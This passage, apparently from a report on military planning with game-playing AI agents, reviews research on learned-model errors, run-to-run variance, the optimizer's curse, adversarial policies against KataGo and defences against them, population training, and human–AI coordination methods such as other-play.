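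Many of those unlikely sequences were probably bad play, which a planner wouldn't need to evaluate. The researchers therefore also used each agent's model from one stage of training to evaluate its policy from another. The models were most accurate for the policy from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating policies that the agent learned later. Those unfamiliar policies generally played better, so a planner would have needed to evaluate them accurately. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five actions are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

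In the last experiment, He and colleagues tested how these errors affect planning. To isolate the learned model, they replaced the search's value estimates with random play inside the model. For comparison, they ran the same search with the game's true rules. They ran both searches with and without guidance from the policy's move probabilities.

| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
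|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy's guidance | Worked to some extent, far below the true rules | Failed completely | Failed completely |
| With the policy's guidance | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations | No better than the policy alone |

Even where guided search helped, it improved on the policy much less than search with the true rules did. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the guided search visited sequences on which the model's errors were smaller. The guidance therefore saves time and also keeps the search away from actions that the model predicts badly. This is reasonable for an agent that only has to choose its own moves, but it doesn't help a planner who wants to evaluate an unusual plan, because the model is unfamiliar with such plans.

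These results come from small tasks and only one learning method. A military program that searches with its simulator's actual rules, as AlphaZero does with the rules of its games, would avoid the errors of a learned model. But it would still need value estimates wherever its search stops, and the Tic-Tac-Toe errors came from a program that knew the rules exactly.

### One good training run

A predictor can also be fairly accurate without being useful for training. Zou and colleagues built their GuanDan predictor to test this. Their agents normally learned from a target that added the levels gained or lost in a round to the match result (+1 or −1). But the same gain can matter a great deal late in a close match and very little early on. On the held-out matches, a model that accounted for this difference predicted winners slightly better than one that didn't, with a log loss of 0.540 compared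 with 0.545. The improvement was statistically reliable on log loss but not on the Brier score.

The researchers froze the predictor and added the change in predicted win probability over each round to the agent's training target. They then trained pairs of agents from the same starting policy, one with the extra term and a baseline without it.

One of the agents with the extra term won about 57% of its individual matches against its baseline. The two played 1,000 pairs of matches, swapping teams within each pair. The agent won both matches in 293 pairs, split 557 and lost both in 150, for a net score of (293 − 150)/1,000 = 0.143 (95% confidence interval 0.103 to 0.183).

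The researchers then trained five more pairs under a preregistered plan, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. None of the five agents with the extra term beat its baseline. Their average effect was −0.056, with an interval of −0.083 to −0.030. For all ten runs together, Zou and colleagues report an average of −0.030, with an interval of −0.084 to 0.025. The simple average of the two groups' published means would be −0.011, but zero is well within the margin of error for either average.

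The results of the first five runs had already varied widely. The table gives the advantage over the baseline, with both agents measured against their common starting policy:

| Training run | First test, 200 pairs | Retest, 500 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.145 | +0.128 |
| 2 | +0.135 | +0.182 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.102 |
| 4 | +0.155 | −0.044 |
| 5 | −0.140 | −0.038 |

The agent that scored 0.143 came from run 1. Its advantage was real, since it persisted in new matches, but all 1,000 pairs tested that same agent. Another 10,000 pairs would have reduced the uncertainty about that agent, but not about what the next training run would produce. Choosing the best of several runs further weakens the evidence that the extra term helps. If the term had no effect, and each run was equally likely to end above or below its baseline, at least one of five runs would end above it 97% of the time.

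Zou and colleagues tried to find out why some runs succeeded and others failed. They found no sign that the predictor had become less accurate, that they had chosen the wrong saved versions, or that training had been too short. The cause remains unknown. The study covers one game and one learning method.

Consulting a single trained agent is like seeing only run 1. Training several agents from different random starting points and comparing their plans and probabilities would show how much of the advice depends on luck. This takes several times as much computing, which may be why many developers report only one run.

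### When more search doesn't help

*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents for Slay the Spire 2, a single-player game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights a series of computer-controlled enemies. There is no second player to copy, so the agents learn by playing against the game itself. Each agent was trained once. At the highest difficulty, the six agents win 62–77% of their games without search and 68–80% with it. Human players who upload their results win 11–20%, although this group includes players of every level.

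The agents' average win rates were very predictable. They won 645 of 866 games on a public livestream, compared with the 642.5 expected from earlier tests. Those tests ran the game's own code, so there was almost no simulator error.

Results in individual games were much less stable. Chen and colleagues had 15 saved versions of one agent play the same 1,000 starting set-ups. The versions all came from late in the same training run and had similar average win rates. In 783 of the set-ups, some versions won and others lost. Even two versions fewer than 50 training updates apart had different results in 14% of games. A planner usually cares about one particular operation, and the forecast for it may depend on when training stopped.

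The agents search only in the hardest fights, which adds between 2.7 and 5.8 percentage points to the win rate. Chen and colleagues think that the value estimates are what keeps search from adding more, and they reach this view mostly by ruling out other explanations:

- Raising the number of simulations from 32 to 128 or 256 changed the win rate by −0.3 and −0.2 points, so the search wasn't short of computing time.
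- Two independent searches of the same situation chose the same action 94% of the time, so chance differences between searches weren't the main problem.
- A test version that could see the future, including the order of the cards, won only 2.8 points more, so hidden information wasn't the main problem either.

Results from a separate program suggest that the agent had room to improve. The program could also see the future, but it used its own search instead of the agent's value estimates. The developers tested it on 241 positions from games that one agent had gone on to lose in the last two fights, with the random events redrawn. It won both fights from 79% of the positions, while the agent did so from 41% without search and 46% with it. Part of that gap comes from knowing the future, which no real player does, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the gap better play could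 close.

In a check on 359 late positions, the value estimates correlated strongly (0.92) with the results of playing on from there. Estimates that correlate this well can still have large errors when comparing two similar options, which search has to do. But when the developers trained a more accurate value estimator for one agent, its search became no stronger (the change was −1.3 points, with an interval of −3.4 to +0.9). It is therefore plausible but unproven that errors in the value estimates limit search.

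A small local error in the value estimates can distort an AI's behaviour. In one bug, the estimates were too low on the screens that appear just after a fight, which made finishing a fight look worse than prolonging it. The developers had to change how they assigned credit in training to fix this.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate from among many adds another error, even if every estimate is right on average. Each estimate is the true value plus some error, so the top plan is likely to be good but also likely to be overestimated. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

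Suppose a staff compares 20 plans, each with a real 50% chance of success, and the program's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the best-looking plan appears to succeed about 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59% of the time, although its real chance is still 50%. With 5 plans the figure would be 56%, and with 100 plans 63%. Comparing more plans therefore makes the forecast for the best-looking one more optimistic, even when none of the extra plans is any better.

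Unfamiliar plans make this worse because their estimates have larger errors. If ten of the 20 plans were familiar, with errors of 2 points, and ten were unfamiliar, with errors of 10 points, an unfamiliar plan would have the highest estimate about 99% of the time, and the highest estimate would average about 65%. The program would then seem to have discovered a strong new plan when it had only picked the one whose chances it overestimated most.

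The standard correction is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind:

corrected estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here x is the program's estimate, m is the average true success rate of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true success rates, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. In the example with 20 equal plans, τ is zero, so w is zero and every estimate becomes 50%. If τ and σ are both 5 percentage points, w is 0.5, and an estimate of 62% becomes 56%.

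When the errors differ in size, shrinkage can also change which plan ranks first. With m still at 50% and τ at 5 points, a familiar plan's estimate of 58%, with an error of 2 points, shrinks only to about 57%. An unfamiliar plan's estimate of 65%, with an error of 10 points, shrinks to 53%, so the familiar plan is the better choice.

The search in AlphaDefect includes a comparable safeguard. Its newer version overrules the policy's preferred action only if another action's value is higher by more than 0.06 × ln(r), where r is how many times more probable the preferred action is under the policy. Less probable actions therefore need a larger lead. If r is 10, the lead must exceed about 0.14, on a scale where a won game earns about 7.

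The shrinkage formula assumes that the true success rates and the errors are both normally distributed, and that the errors are independent and average zero. It also needs values for m, τ and σ. If σ is known, the spread of the estimates can be used to estimate τ, because their variance should be about τ² + σ². For example, if 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points and σ is also 5 points, nearly all the differences between the estimates are noise. But σ is hard to know for plans unlike anything in training, which are the ones that need the most correction.

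A simpler remedy is to test the chosen plan again on new simulated games and report only the new result. In the GuanDan study, the result for run 4, the apparent winner, fell from +0.155 to −0.044 on new matches. Chen and colleagues chose one agent's search settings using the same games on which they measured a 5.8-point gain from search. On new games, the gain was 4.2 points. The drop is within the margin of error, but in the direction expected from the optimizer's curse.

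A retest removes only the luck of which games the staff simulated. Errors that the plans share remain after both the retest and shrinkage. If a single network or the simulator overrates every plan that uses the northern road, those plans will look just as good in the new games.

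## Opponents the agent never met in training

New simulated games also keep the same opponent. An agent trained by self-play has faced only the policies its own training produced. A real enemy may play differently, and may study the agent to find the most damaging strategy against it. Exploitability measures how much damage such an enemy could do.

### Four plans with the same forecast

For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game,

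exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, σ)

Here v is the value of the game, u(π, σ) is the average payoff of π against an opponent who plays σ, and the minimum runs over every policy the opponent could choose. The σ that gives the minimum is the best response to π. In the North/South game, v is 0.48, and four possible attackers compare as follows:

| Attacker's policy | Success against the equilibrium defender | Success against the best response | Exploitability |
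|---|---|---|---|
| Always North | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Always South | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| North 30%, South 70% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

A value estimate learned from games against the equilibrium defender would be 0.48 for all four policies, so it couldn't tell them apart.

The best response assumes an opponent who knows the attacker's policy. A defender who faces one secret attack doesn't know it and may well guard the wrong road. But an army that plans many operations with the same program leaves a record of its habits, and an enemy who obtains a copy of the program can run it to learn the policy.

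### Ratings and cycles

Developers often track an agent's progress with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. A player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against it. This prediction works if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.

Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. If one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other. All three end up with the same rating, which predicts an even contest between any two of them, although one is certain to win. More generally, a rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met, so it puts no limit on how badly the player could do against someone new.

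*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) suggests that unfamiliar opponents matter less for strong players. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents the number of different styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, because players of moderate skill can succeed in many ways, and narrows towards the upper tip, because there are few ways to play almost perfectly. A program that became skilled enough through self-play would therefore be at little risk from unusual opponents.

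In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program far stronger than any human is safe from such cycles. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

### The attack on KataGo

The researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat one particular opponent, in this case KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. In the game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

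Its training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

- The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since its aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
- When its search looked ahead, it drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. An AlphaZero-style program would have assumed that the opponent thinks as it does.
- It began with random parameters and faced a series of harder opponents. The first was an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later version, and then to the final version with increasing amounts of search.

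Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, a version about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the scoring rules in use, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are doomed. KataGo had trained on those rules, so passing early was a real error. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

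They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole of it. This adversary used 14% of KataGo's training computation, although it played less than 2% as many games, because games against an opponent that searches a great deal are expensive. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

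| KataGo's search simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures have margins of error of 10 to 13 percentage points. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If both sides play each colour equally often, the value of Go is a 50% win rate, so KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 simulations is at least 47 percentage points.

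More search helps. For each of ten lost games, an expert on the team found the last position from which KataGo could have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 simulations, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The adversary seems to have learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. In five positions from games KataGo lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

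The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and after it played more than 2,300 games on a public server, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It may have lost some games because it modeled its human opponents as copies of KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The spinning top may still describe nearly perfect play well. If so, KataGo is further from the tip than its record against people suggested.

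In games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the adversary captured the ring. Checking the forecasts against self-play games would have shown much smaller errors, because such positions hardly ever arose there. The adversary's forecasts for the same games were less confident and changed more slowly.

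An enemy may be able to mount such an attack without access to the program. The adversary itself transferred poorly. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But the weakness carried over much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by reading the game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same idea against several other leading programs.

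Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Long use against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence that a program has no such flaw. The researchers acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Also, most enemies can't practise a million times against a frozen copy of a planning system.

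### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tests three ways to remove the weakness. Go should be a favourable case for a defender because the programs are far better than people, the rules allow an attacker few kinds of action, and people can easily learn to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. In December 2022 he began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against a network that had the same defence and used 4,096 simulations per move. The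 project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls the defence partially successful.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, which had at least twice as much of this training. One of their new adversaries exploits a completely different flaw by setting up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the capture is illegal because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. As a result, a dead group of the adversary's stones survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

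The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With 256 simulations per move, each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. But each new adversary found another version of the ring attack. KataGo had to learn to defend against these versions almost one at a time, although people see little difference between them and can defend against all of them about equally well.

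The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 simulations per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

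New adversaries beat all three:

| Defended program | Type of attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
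| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the defended program's computation, but its win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo's search rose from 512 to 4,096 simulations. Blocking one known attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but someone would first have to find those attacks.

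After the transformer result, self-play remains a likely cause, though the researchers can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way may never learn that it misjudges rings, because its opponent doesn't attack the rings it builds.

According to the project's training site, KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and added the first transformer networks to its main training run in August. These networks are stronger and more efficient than the earlier models. No one appears to have published an adversarial test of them, so the 2024 experiments remain the best evidence on KataGo's robustness. Those experiments give little reason to expect that changing the network removes the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that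 a much deeper transformer would.

### What a failed attack can prove

Since nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, researchers train an exploiter, as in the KataGo attack, and measure how often it wins. Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method, approximate best response, around the same time. Like the KataGo attack, it uses AlphaZero-style training and takes the opponent's replies from the opponent's own policy. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations per move.

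This method can only give a lower bound. The best response is by definition at least as damaging as any other opponent, so for every exploiter σ′,

v − u(π, σ′) ≤ exploitability(π)

Suppose an exploiter trains against an attacker who always goes South, but learns to guard South only 80% of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. The measured exploitability is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12, below the true value of 0.18. If training had stopped when the exploiter was guarding South 40% of the time, the measured exploitability would have been zero.

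A successful exploiter therefore proves that a policy has a weakness, but an unsuccessful one may have failed only because it trained too little or started in the wrong place. The separately trained adversary won 4% of its games against the nine-round KataGo at 4,096 simulations, and a team that had tested with that adversary alone might have declared the problem nearly solved. The final adversary of the series won 42% against the same program, even when KataGo used 16 times as much search.

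Even a 42% win rate doesn't raise the lower bound above zero, because an equally strong player would win 50% of the time. It is still alarming, since the adversary is generally a very weak player. A competent player using the same trick could presumably win more often.

Training exploiters also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses less and requires no training. It searches for a varied collection of game situations in which an existing agent plays badly. The search can point to weaknesses, but an opponent would still have to bring those situations about.

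### Evenly matched agents with different weaknesses

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) tested how exploitable agents are in a card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin built an agent that guesses the opponent's hidden cards many times, plans a full turn against each set of guesses, and picks the plan with the best average result. This kind of search has no theoretical guarantee in games with hidden information, so it might have made the agent easier to exploit.

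In 10,000 official games, a version of Rubin's search agent beat ByteRL 51.35% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.37% to 52.33%). Rubin then trained a separate exploiter to beat each of three agents, ByteRL and two versions of the search agent. The exploiters' win rates levelled off at 90.1% against ByteRL, 61.9% against the version that made 16 guesses, and 69.3% against the version that made 64. Agents that were almost equal when they played each other therefore differed by up to 28 percentage points against exploiters trained to beat them.

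The gap is large, but Rubin trained only one exploiter per agent, and another run might have found a better attack. Unlike in the official games, the search agents in the exploitability tests knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and they searched less. Rubin did not measure the exploitability of the version that won the 10,000 games. Still, the result fits the KataGo experiments, in which search made the program harder to beat but still exploitable.

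An opponent can cause trouble without looking for weaknesses. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pits teams of two agents against each other in short Minecraft contests. The researchers' agents use a language model to write a plan, review each game, and revise the plan for the next one. Unlike AlphaZero, they learn without changing the model's parameters. The researchers had the agents play 20 games against an identical team and regularly tested them against scripted opponents.

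In Mushroom War, a contest where the best way to gather points depends little on the other team, self-play reduced the average deficit against the scripted opponents from 8 points to 1.8 after 15 games. In Dash & Dine, where teams compete for ingredients and can destroy each other's crops, the average result fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 games. Schipper and colleagues conclude that the agents had adapted too closely to their own tactics.

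Each of those averages comes from only about 15 two-minute games, so the exact values are uncertain. The pattern was similar in a separate test. After five games of Dash & Dine against one scripted opponent, the agents finished 2.7 points ahead of that opponent on average, but 2.0 points behind a different one. In the Big 2 experiments described earlier, however, training against the agent's current version gave the best results against every scripted opponent. Whether self-play prepares an agent for unfamiliar opponents evidently depends on the game and the learning method. A later section covers the further problems that arise with human opponents, who are often weaker than the agent but make different mistakes.

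### Training against a population

Since one opponent teaches too little, several methods train against a whole population. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds the population systematically. Smith and Wellman (2024), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with a few policies for each player.
2. Simulate games between every combination of policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
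3. Find an equilibrium of the game in that table, which tells each player how often to use each of its policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player that does as well as possible against the other side's equilibrium mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

In the North/South game, suppose the attacker starts with only "go North" and the defender with only "guard South". The attack succeeds 90% of the time. The attacker has no better reply to "guard South", but the defender does better by guarding North, so PSRO adds that policy. In the new equilibrium, the defender always guards North and the attack succeeds 20% of the time. The attacker's best reply is to go South, so PSRO adds that policy too. The table now contains the full game. Its equilibrium is the familiar pair of mixtures, with a value of 0.48, and neither side can find a policy that improves on it.

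When neither player can gain by switching to an exact best response, the current mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game, even if the table contains only a small fraction of all possible policies. In a large game, however, step 4 relies on reinforcement learning, which finds only approximate best responses. A better reply may therefore exist even when the search finds none, as it may when an exploiter fails.

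Training takes a lot of computation because every new policy needs its own run. The payoff table also grows quickly. With 20 policies on each side, there are 400 pairings, so filling the table at 1,000 games per pairing takes 400,000 games. Three players with 20 policies each would have 8,000 combinations.

Smith and Wellman tried to reduce the amount of play this requires with Dyna-PSRO, which also learns a model of the game and uses it to generate extra practice for each new policy. They tested it on three games and measured regret, the total amount the players could gain by switching to another policy. In a game where two players pick apples for one point each, Dyna-PSRO reached zero regret after 3.2 million short sequences of play. Ordinary PSRO's lowest regret within 20 million sequences was 5.45 points. Dyna-PSRO also did better in the other two games, by smaller margins.

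Zero regret here means that no player could gain by switching to any policy that either method had found, so an undiscovered policy might still exploit the result. Smith and Wellman also tried filling in the payoff table with the learned model instead of the real game, but the model's small errors built up over each game and made the payoffs and equilibria quite inaccurate.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, was trained in a league, a less formal method than PSRO. Its main agents played against themselves and saved versions of every agent in the league, with extra games against the opponents that beat them most. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and the main agents then had to learn to beat them. Ordinary self-play does not include this search for hostile opponents.

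Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with PSRO or DeepNash's learning rule might automatically find the ring attack and correct the weakness, but nobody seems to have tried this on a superhuman Go program. Their nine-round defence resembled a small league with a single exploiter, which kept producing variations on one attack. A larger league would probably need more exploiters, and they would have to find different weaknesses. DeepNash's rule may not protect the program either, since Rudolph and colleagues found it no better than well-tuned PPO in smaller games.

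## Games with more than one stable outcome

Leagues and PSRO train policies to be hard to exploit, which in a two-player zero-sum game means getting close to an equilibrium. Any equilibrium will do, because the first player's equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game and the second player's holds the first to at most that value. The result is still exactly the value if the two policies come from different equilibria, so neither program does worse because they were trained separately.

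This depends on the players having opposite interests. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a competitive game, a program plans for the worst case, a payoff of 3, but its human opponent makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In a cooperative game, the program's plan assumes its partner will help it reach a payoff of 8, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. Partners can also get a poor result when neither makes a mistake.

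### Two partners and two channels

Two partners each choose radio channel A or B without talking. They score 1 if they pick the same channel and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Choosing at random is a third equilibrium, with an average score of 0.5, but the partners soon move away from it during training because once one slightly favours a channel, the other does best by always choosing that channel.

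Each training run therefore settles on one channel at random. Partners from the same run score 1.0 together, but partners from different runs match only half the time, so the average cross-play score is 0.5. Each run's value estimate is 1.0, which would pass any calibration test that used the run's own games.

Games with more than two players cause a similar problem, even when the payoffs always add up to the same total. Suppose three players share a prize of 1, and each names one of the others as an ally. If two players name each other, they take half each and the third gets nothing. If no two do, each gets a third. Any of the three possible alliances is an equilibrium, because neither ally can gain by switching and the outsider can't change the result alone. One training run may therefore produce a value estimate of 0 for a player, and another run may produce 0.5 for the same player.

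Cross-play tests can reveal the problem. Suppose there are S training runs, and J(i, j) is the average score when run i supplies the first partner and run j the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages as

self-play score = (1/S) Σ J(i, i)

cross-play score = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(i, j), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

A large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on conventions they formed in training. If four runs settle on A, A, A and B, the self-play score is 1.0. Six of the 12 pairings between different runs match, so the cross-play score is 0.5.

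### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and put the soup in a dish. The researchers built five kitchens and counted the points earned in 400 time steps.

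They used about 16 recorded games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained an imitation model on each half to copy what people did in similar situations. One model was a practice partner for agents in training, and the other stood in for people in the tests.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but scored far lower with the stand-in, struggling to match even the plain imitation model. Agents trained with the practice partner did much better with the stand-in. Some of the self-play agents' drop was unavoidable because the stand-in is a worse cook than they are. But its lack of skill doesn't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored well above the self-play agents.

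The researchers observed behavior that may explain what went wrong. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one, so they waited for the human to deliver a soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the practice partner beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Overall, their advantage over ordinary self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The researchers left out 41 games because they were broken off or because the participant seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooking. With those games included, the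 p-value rises to 0.06. The effect was also weaker than with the stand-in, perhaps because real people learn to work around an agent's habits.

Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's policy to predict what the human partners would do next. The self-play policies predicted people poorly, and the imitation models did considerably better. For a planner who wants to forecast the other side's behaviour, this is a more direct warning than the cooking scores.

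One of their suggestions was to train a single agent in many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that this isn't always enough. In a simple task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, a self-play agent trained with many goal positions still did badly with unfamiliar partners. The paper's method first trains a population of self-play agents in many environments, then trains a final agent to work with all of them. The population contained different conventions, such as in one Overcooked position where some agents tended to walk left and others to go up to the pot. In a test with 73 people, teams scored higher with the final agent than with any of five alternatives, although it had never trained in the two kitchens used.

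Conventions between people also take time to form. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one round of Overcooked to the next as they worked out shared strategies, while the scores of human–AI pairs stayed flat. People with an AI partner made more of the deliveries themselves, but this had no visible effect on the score. In a test with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that human–AI teams generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience with the game, so the gap may reflect skill as well as conventions.

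Such tests are small, and most use the same game. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) also had 40 participants. *CooT* (2025) had 36, who played eight rounds with each agent so that the agent could adapt to them. Imitation models are cheaper to test with than people but can't fully replace them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how people and models divided the cooking and delivering in three kitchens, and the models covered only part of the range of human behaviour.

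### Other-play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues looked for a way to avoid arbitrary conventions without human data. In their main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Self-play learns to pull one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0 with itself. Another run probably picks a different one, so two runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-play changes the training objective to

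maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' policies. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine identical levers. Other-play training applies a random relabelling to the partner's policy. If both policies are to pull lever 3, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the pair scores 0.11 on average. No relabelling affects the 0.9 lever, so agents trained with other-play learn to pull it and score 0.9 with any other agent trained the same way.

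Other-play works only if some option differs from the rest, as the 0.9 lever does. In the channel game, A and B are fully interchangeable, so every policy scores 0.5 under the new objective. The method also assumes that the designers know the symmetries in advance and that the partner was also trained with other-play. A human partner may treat "identical" options differently. For example, left and right are symmetrical in a driving simulator, but people in any one country have already agreed which side to use.

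Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. The maximum score is 25. The symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and tested every pairing over 10,000 games:

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
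|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

A developer who looked only at the self-play scores would have seen almost no difference between the methods. In one failed pairing of ordinary agents, the first used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card". Other-play rules out conventions that depend on a particular colour but still allows others. For example, one agent learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

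Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same shuffled decks, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in three. The result is encouraging, though 15.75 is far below the 22 points that other-play agents score with one another.

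Later researchers have relaxed the requirement for exact symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses relabellings that only have to preserve the scores of the best self-play policies. Agents trained with just 11 of these relabellings coordinated well in Hanabi cross-play.

### Diplomacy without human data

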